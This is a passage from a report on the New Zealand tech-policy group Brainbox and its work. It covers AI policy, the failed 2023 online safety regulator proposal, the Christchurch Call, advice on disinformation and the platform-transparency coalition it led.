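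No public record shows that a tribunal ran the pilot. Statutes are further ahead, because New Zealand Legislation's *Developer API* lets software search for Acts and bills and download them in a structured format. The API supplies their text, but not rules that a computer can run.

Judgments are harder to open up because they are about real people. A decision on an injury claim may describe someone's medical history, and a stranger might never come across it today. If every judgment were easy to search in bulk, an employer could check job applicants in seconds. This privacy risk is a good reason to start with a small pilot, but it doesn't justify reserving the best access for those who can pay.

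### Brainbox and New Zealand's AI policy

Barraclough's views on AI policy are recorded mainly in slides from two talks, which give little of the reasoning. In March 2024 Barraclough predicted that New Zealand wouldn't pass a general AI Act like the European Union's, because it would be hard to write and enforce, companies might leave a small market, and privacy, health and safety, and other laws already applied. Barraclough expected any new law to be targeted, for example at crimes using synthetic media, and wanted rules for the people who use AI rather than for the software.

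The prediction has held up so far. In July 2025 the government published its first national AI strategy, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which promised "light-touch, principles-based policy" and estimated that AI could add NZ$76 billion to GDP by 2038. Regulators have followed the same approach. In November 2026 the Commerce Commission told businesses that existing consumer and competition law covers their use of AI, and that it was not trying to regulate the technology, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026).

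Critics think existing law isn't enough. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* (2025), Andrew Lensen argued that the strategy neglected ethical and social risks. IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation* reported that in September 2025 more than 20 experts, including Lensen, asked for binding rules and a national oversight body. A year later the Labour Party promised to set up an AI office and an online safety regulator if it won the 2026 election, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

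Barraclough's position falls between the two camps. The 2024 slides recommended that the government say clearly whether it would legislate further, base its approach on human rights, help to shape international standards, and train people to audit digital systems. The government has largely done the first. Events at MBIE, the ministry that publishes the national strategy, suggest that the last needs more work. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports that the ministry dropped plans for an internal AI policy in March 2026, although staff had raised concerns about risk assessment and Māori control of data. The ministry preferred to manage AI through its existing technology oversight.

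That same month, seven people at the ministry tested Microsoft's Copilot on drafting ministers' replies to letters. Copilot made some things up, and most staff accepted its first draft or changed very little. The assessment still relied on human review to catch mistakes, although a reviewer who rarely changes anything is a poor safeguard. It also recommended expanding the use of AI to all common processes. This is the problem of "reasonable reliability" that Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes raised in 2021.

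In a second talk, also in March 2026, Barraclough doubted that the government should build its own large AI model. The government would need computing power, energy, data, skilled staff and long-term funding all at once, and officials would have to decide what the model could say, which raises free-speech concerns. Barraclough wanted several organisations, including iwi (Māori tribes), to share infrastructure and adapt existing models instead. This seems realistic because New Zealand has very few suitable chips, and one set of them belonged to a company in liquidation.

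Brainbox's most concrete contribution is the NZ AI Policy Tracker, a free collection of policy documents, legislation and official information releases. It began as a way to give everyone the same starting point, since few people have time to read all the material. For the 2026 talk, Barraclough searched more than 210 documents from the tracker and related collections for ten topics related to national control of AI. Privacy and oversight came out as "very strong". The main gap was in adapting models to New Zealand, which Barraclough said nobody had tested properly. But a search like this mostly measures how much officials have written about a subject. MBIE, for example, had many documents about responsible AI when it dropped its own policy.

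## Online harms, the Christchurch Call and platform transparency

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content online. The commitments are voluntary, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry's page *Christchurch Call*.

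The Call gave governments and companies three protocols for coordinating their response to a similar attack, and MFAT credits it with making an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, independent. But nobody can enforce the pledge. In mid-2023 the Christchurch video reappeared on Twitter, which supported the Call. According to *A balancing act*, a briefing by the law firm Bell Gully, Twitter at first refused to remove the video because the account hadn't broken Twitter's own policies, but took it down after New Zealand officials and a newspaper got involved.

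### Brainbox's links to the Call

Governments and companies settled the wording of the Call between themselves. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation*, they consulted civil society groups only once the text was final and could no longer be changed. New Zealand and France then tried to make up for this by creating the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, whose members come from non-profit groups, universities and the technical community.

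Brainbox's documented links to the Call are indirect, and there is no clear record that it helped to write the Call or joined the network. On 30 August 2023 it co-hosted a seminar on platform accountability with the European Union's delegation and Victoria University of Wellington, then wrote the policy paper *Digital Futures*. The paper introduces two panellists, the community advocate Anjum Rahman and the official Paul Ash, as influential contributors to the Call. It introduces Barraclough, also a panellist, as someone who works on disinformation, AI and content regulation.

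The paper contrasts two ways to influence platforms. The EU has a huge market and can impose duties by law. New Zealand has little leverage over global companies, so it used diplomacy and negotiated the Call's 25 commitments in eight weeks. Brainbox thought each side could learn from the other, although by then New Zealand officials also wanted a law.

### The 2023 proposal for a regulator

The Department of Internal Affairs, which is responsible for policy on harmful content, had been reviewing the rules since 2021. The two main statutes on content were about 30 years old and largely didn't cover social media. In June 2023 the department published a proposal called "Safer Online Services and Media Platforms", which would have regulated platforms rather than individual posts.

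The Department of Internal Affairs' *Safer Online Services and Media Platforms* (2023) proposed that Parliament set broad safety goals and industry groups write codes of practice explaining how to meet them. An independent regulator would approve the codes and check that platforms followed them. The codes would cover complaints, reducing the spread of unsafe content, and reporting on results. The duties would apply to services with an expected 100,000 New Zealand viewers or 25,000 account holders a year, and the regulator could add smaller services that posed a serious risk. The regulator could also issue warnings, order a platform to fix a problem and seek civil penalties.

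Suppose a video app kept recommending extreme dieting clips to teenagers. The clips are legal, so the regulator couldn't order the app to delete them. But it could ask whether the app's recommendation system met the code, and act if it didn't. It could order the quick removal of illegal material, such as a video of child abuse.

Brainbox had taken part in the department's 2022 consultation and responded to the proposal the day after it came out, in *DIA Media Regulation Overhaul Shows Promise, But Deserves Rigorous Public Scrutiny*. Barraclough welcomed the independent regulator, the outside audits and the focus on systems. The proposal would not make any new kinds of content illegal, and Barraclough thought it right to keep decisions about content away from politicians.

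Barraclough worried mainly about the regulator's indirect power. The department said the regulator would have no say over editorial decisions. But a regulator that judges whether a platform or newspaper handles "harmful content" well enough will influence what that company publishes, even if it never mentions a particular article. Barraclough therefore wanted the regulator to disclose more than the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law, requires. This was a sensible response to the risk, and more useful than a promise not to interfere.

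Barraclough also questioned the proposal's scope. It covered traditional media, although it wasn't clear what was wrong with the existing rules for them, and it left out the Harmful Digital Communications Act, the main law on what people send each other online. A person facing online abuse would still have had to use a separate system, even though the department wanted to make it simpler to get help.

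The Classification Office's *Submission on the Safer Online Services and Media Platforms public consultation* (2023) also backed codes and an independent regulator, but mostly asked for stronger protection. The office, which can ban or restrict films and other publications, wanted to keep legal age limits for material just short of the threshold for a ban, such as some footage of real killings. It expected a code to require age checks for pornography. The office had a stake in the outcome because the proposal would have repealed the Act that gives it its powers.

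Supporters disagreed most sharply over who should write the codes. Inclusive Aotearoa Collective Tāhono, a community group co-led by Rahman, welcomed the regulator but objected to leaving content standards to industry. It had spent two years asking for affected communities to have a proper part in an existing voluntary code. Surprisingly, Reddit also didn't want industry to write the rules. Barraclough answered that the regulator could and should reject a code that lacked enough community input. That safeguard is useful, but companies would still write the first draft, and the regulator would probably find it easier to ask for changes than to start again.

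### How the proposal ended

The government changed in late 2023. In May 2024 the new internal affairs minister, Brooke van Velden of the ACT party, dropped the proposal, arguing that "harm" was too subjective and that regulating legal content threatened free speech. She also pointed out that most submissions had opposed the proposal.

That was true, but the numbers are misleading because 18,978 of the 20,281 submissions (94%) came from templates on the websites of the Free Speech Union and Voices for Freedom, a group that had campaigned against Covid vaccines. Among 105 separate submissions from organisations, more than half were positive and only about a tenth were negative, according to RNZ's *Media oversight one-stop-shop stopped* (2024). In the press release *DIA's report on Safer Online Platforms overwhelmingly in favour of free expression*, Braddon-Parsons (2024) claimed that Free Speech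 Union supporters alone made almost 19,000 submissions, although the department's count of template submissions covers both groups.

People who fill in a template may sincerely hold the view it expresses, so a minister shouldn't ignore thousands of template submissions. But these submissions are poor evidence about the details of a proposal. ACT's own leader, David Seymour, had made a similar point about those opposing his assisted dying bill.

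The large platforms had not fought the idea either. Google, Meta, Snap, Reddit, TikTok and X all agreed that the current system was outdated, and none argued that self-regulation was enough, according to The Conversation's *Big tech companies were open to online safety regulation*. Their support came with conditions, such as flexible goals instead of detailed rules. Large companies can afford to comply with codes more easily than small rivals, so their support doesn't show that the proposal was good, but it does make it harder to argue that it would have been unworkable.

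### Online safety after the 2026 election

New Zealand still has no online safety regulator. Someone who faces abuse can complain to Netsafe, an online safety organisation, or go to the District Court, but each case is handled separately. Nobody has the job of checking how a platform's systems work.

The idea of a regulator came back in March 2026, however, when a select committee studying harm to young people recommended one. The committee also recommended more legal liability for platforms, disclosure about their algorithms and work on an age limit of 16 for social media. InternetNZ's *Inquiry into youth online harm* supported the regulator and the disclosure rules but opposed the age limit, calling it a "blunt band-aid on a broken regulatory system". InternetNZ worried about privacy, because platforms can't tell who is under 16 without checking everyone else too.

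The government started with the age limit, introducing a bill in August 2026 that would require platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s off, for example by estimating a user's age from their face. Platforms would also have to assess the risks they create for children and report on what they are doing about them. The National Party's coalition partners, ACT and New Zealand First, said they would vote against the bill, and it didn't reach a first reading, according to NEWS WIRE's *Social media ban for under 16s introduced* (2026).

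The final election results, on 27 November, left the coalition with 65 of 130 seats, so it needed support from the centrist Opportunity party to stay in power (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). But an online safety law might not depend on the coalition. National has 40 seats and Labour has 36 (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026), which together make a comfortable majority. Labour supports the age limit, and also wants a duty of care and the regulator it promised before the election (interest.co.nz, *Labour backs under-16 social media ban*). National and Labour could pass at least the age limit together, if National were willing to defy its partners.

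A duty of care is a legal duty to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, without waiting for a complaint. Australia's parliament passed a law imposing one on 26 November 2026. It covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. An earlier review had recommended fines on that scale, which would have been about A$13 billion for Meta based on its 2024 revenue, according to Information Age's *Govt delays big tech duty of care*.

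Supporters argue that an age limit leaves the product unchanged. If an app's design pushes people towards harmful videos, a 17-year-old will still see them. Amnesty International's *Select Committee calls for online platform transparency and accountability* (2026) made this case with Rahman, who wanted companies to find and reduce risks when they design their services. Australia's experience with its own age limit supports this argument. Platforms removed nearly five million accounts within a week, but *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations* (MacManus, 2026) reported that Australia's regulator later found more than 80% of underage teenagers were still getting onto the apps.

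PILLAR NZ rightly objected that leaving a harmful post up could cost a company billions, while deleting a lawful one costs it almost nothing. Companies will therefore delete too much. A law can reduce this problem by penalising companies for bad systems instead of individual posts, but it can't eliminate it, because deleting more is often the cheapest way to make a system look safe. A regulator would need to know how often platforms remove lawful posts and how many of those they restore on appeal.

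Howell and Potgieter, academics who study technology policy, argued that New Zealand doesn't need its own law because most content comes from overseas and a small country can benefit from voluntary codes and the rules that larger markets impose. This works when a company changes its product worldwide. But if the company changes its product only where the law requires it, or the law gives rights only to people in the larger market, New Zealanders don't benefit unless their own Parliament acts.

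On balance, the case for some kind of regulator is stronger than the case for copying Australia's fines. The 2023 proposal was milder than the Australian law, and most of the organisations that wrote their own submissions supported it or took no position.

### Advice on disinformation

Brainbox was also working on disinformation while the consultation on the regulator was under way. In July 2023 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) brought together eight people with backgrounds in law, journalism, research and community work as the Multi-Stakeholder Group to advise on it. Brainbox wrote the first draft of the group's report, *Strengthening civil society resilience to mis- and disinformation in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024), after group discussions and interviews with the members, who then revised it. The report's conclusions are therefore the group's and not necessarily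 Brainbox's.

The group wanted community organisations to lead, with government support but without government deciding what is true. It also asked for more research, because estimates of the amount of disinformation in New Zealand depend heavily on how researchers define and measure it.

The group's own definitions show how difficult this is. It defined disinformation as provably false or misleading information spread with intent to harm "and/or" that could reasonably be expected to cause harm. It defined misinformation as false information spread without intent to deceive or harm. A false claim about a dangerous cure, shared by someone who believes it, fits both definitions, even though the group said that intent separated them.

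The members disagreed about whether the government should fund community projects. Paul Rishworth, a human rights barrister, wasn't certain from the research provided that disinformation, rather than ordinary political disagreement or separate problems such as harassment, was causing harm in New Zealand. Rishworth supported more research but not a body that would hand out government money. Brent Carey, the head of Netsafe, also opposed a single body for distributing funds and preferred specific projects with measurable results. Publishing these objections made the report more credible, since hiding disagreements would have reflected badly on a project about trust.

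In its June 2024 response, the government agreed that community organisations should lead but said it didn't plan to set up or fund such a role (DPMC, 2024). It supported more research in principle but offered no more money beyond work it had already commissioned, and it put off the question of community funding.

### The transparency coalition

Brainbox had more control over its international work on transparency. In 2021 Denmark's foreign ministry launched Tech for Democracy, a programme in which groups of governments, companies and civil society organisations worked on particular problems. One of these groups was the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency. At an event before its launch, Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that policymakers kept calling for transparency but that very few could define it.

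The coalition started in February 2022, and Brainbox became its first project lead that April. The project lead ran the coalition day to day, supervised by a steering group of ten civil society organisations from six countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. The steering group chose an advisory group with members from organisations including Google, Meta, TikTok, UNESCO, the British regulator Ofcom and the Christchurch Call. Advisory group members served as individuals and could comment on plans, but the steering group was in charge. Ordinary coalition members didn't have to endorse anything the coalition published.

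The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the coalition until June 2023. Meta and Google provided the initial funding for the wider project the coalition belonged to, and New Zealand's government helped pay for a website on behalf of the Christchurch Call, according to Brainbox's *The year in review and plans for the future* (2022). Its account of the funding gives no amounts.

Two companies helped pay for a project about what companies like them should disclose, and their staff also sat on its advisory group. Civil society controlled the steering group, which was a real safeguard. But one of the group's ten members, the Global Network Initiative, also supervised Brainbox's work and has technology companies among its own members. Naming the funders was right, but publishing the amounts would have made it easier to judge how much the coalition depended on them.

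By the end of 2022 the coalition had more than 70 members and had held over 100 online meetings. Brainbox had led discussions in Stockholm and Washington and drafted a paper on what stops companies from disclosing more. The coalition's most specific product was a briefing for the European Commission on audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and pay for independent audits, so whoever sets the audit rules has a lot of influence over what the public learns. It is unclear whether the briefing changed those rules. The other results mostly measure the coalition's activity, as is normal for a first year, and don't show that any platform disclosed more.

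### The portal and "meaningful" transparency

The website became the Transparency Initiatives Portal, which Brainbox designed and developed with the Global Network Initiative. It was meant to help people find existing work instead of repeating it. The portal sorts entries into actors, initiatives, events and products. For example, the European Commission would be an actor, the Digital Services Act or a voluntary code would be an initiative, a public hearing would be an event, and a published audit would be a product. These categories help people distinguish between a promise to disclose something and the actual disclosure.

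Brainbox defined the portal's scope broadly because people use platform data to study many other subjects, and it expected the scope to grow to include generative AI. As project lead, it could make small changes alone but had to consult the steering group on significant ones.

"Meaningful" transparency requires more than publishing data. If a platform reports removing 50,000 hateful posts in three months, that number doesn't show how many the platform missed, how many removals were mistakes, or whether it made more mistakes in Māori than in English. A researcher might need the underlying data in a machine-readable format, and someone whose post was removed needs a clear reason and a way to appeal. The Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency's *Potential topics and events* covers these audiences, as well as translation and access for disabled people.

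Brainbox also argued that governments should be open about their dealings with platforms. If officials ask a company to remove posts, the public should be able to find out how often and on what grounds. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a platform is applying its own rules or doing what a government wants.

The coalition outlasted its original funding but may no longer be active. Its last documented event was an online discussion with the Global Network Initiative in April 2024. It is also unclear whether anyone still updates the portal, a map of laws and reports that Brainbox described as a "living resource" needing continued maintenance.

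### Doubts about transparency as a remedy

Disclosure can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Detailed data about who shared a post could help researchers trace a harassment campaign, but a repressive government could use the same data to find its critics. As project lead, Brainbox gave the human rights risks of transparency its highest ratings for urgency and importance in the Action Coalition on Meaningful Transparency's list of possible events.

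At the 2023 seminar, panellists noted that the European Commission was relying on civil society to help analyse the huge volume of information the Digital Services Act would produce, and they called for more funding for this work. The shortage is worse in poorer countries. *Event Summary* (Ross, 2024) described transparency efforts in "Global Majority" countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, as under-resourced, even though the most serious harms often appear there first. EU rules on researchers' access to data don't fully solve this, because they focus on risks within the EU.

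Transparency works best as part of regulation, because someone needs the power to act on the information. If an audit found that an app was recommending self-harm videos to children, a European regulator could fine the company, while New Zealand would have to rely on bad publicity. Brainbox's support in 2023 for audits and an independent regulator fits this view.

The Christchurch Call shows how hard it can be to apply the same standard to governments. Panellists at the seminar agreed it was crucial to hold governments to account, and some thought certain countries had signed the Call without keeping their promises. The Call's advisory network had written reports on how governments were doing, but a majority of its members voted to keep them private after hearing that some countries would stop dealing with the network if it published them. One member, the Internet Governance Project, left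 in protest that November. In *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023), it said the process offered "only the appearance of accountability".
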